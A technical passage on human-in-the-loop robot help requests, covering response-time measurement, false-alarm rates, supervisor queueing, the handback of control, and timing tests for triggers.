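Builders should measure how long people take to answer a request under realistic conditions. Ren and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to label calibration data for a single-step task. If that covered their usual 400 examples, each took about 14 seconds. The labelers were already paying attention, so someone interrupted during other work may take longer.

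#### How many requests a person can handle

Most alarms will be false if real failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the trigger catches 45 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 87% of the other 950 runs, only about one in 20 alarmed runs is a real failure. A supervisor would quickly learn to dismiss the alarms. If false alarms fell to 5% of successful runs, about half of the alarmed runs would be real failures.

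Response time also depends on how many systems each person supervises. Suppose one person supervises ten robots, each robot makes one decision per second, and 1% of decisions cause a false alarm. An alarm then arrives every 10 seconds on average. If each takes 8 seconds to handle, the person is busy 80% of the time, and a new request that arrives at random waits about 16 seconds before the person looks at it. With five robots, the average wait is under 3 seconds. A builder should therefore include time spent in the queue when measuring response time, and test it under a change in conditions that makes many robots uncertain at once.

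#### How to hand control back

In Zhao and colleagues' whiteboard task, the person controlled the arm for 16 steps, and then the robot resumed control unless it requested help again. A fixed period is simple, but it may end in the middle of a difficult movement. LazyDAgger, one of the methods they compared, uses two thresholds instead. In their simulations, the person took over when a classifier predicted a large difference between the robot's action and the person's. The robot resumed control only when the difference had fallen to a tenth of that level. The gap between the thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth, but it keeps the person occupied for longer.

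The robot can stay in control throughout a concept request, as long as the system stores the answer. Otherwise the detector may overwrite it at the next step, triggering the same request again. The builder should set how long each answer remains valid. The position of a moving person, for example, is out of date within a second. The system should also discard an answer early if there are signs that the situation has changed, such as the object leaving the camera's view.

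#### Testing whether requests arrive in time

To test the timing, a builder needs three times for each failed run:

- when the concept estimate first went wrong;
- when the trigger fired;
- the last moment at which a correct answer would have saved the run.

A simulator can find the last step at which a correction still works by restarting the run from successive steps with the concept corrected. Suppose the estimate goes wrong at step 40, the trigger fires at step 46, and a correction works until step 60. If a person needs 20 steps to answer, the correction arrives at step 66 and the run fails. In an ordinary test, the error would still count as flagged.

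During this measurement, the trigger should only record its requests, without stopping the system or calling anyone. Lin and colleagues point out that a trigger that acts on its requests also determines which later steps anyone can observe. The builder can then run the system again with real people answering and count how many more runs succeed.
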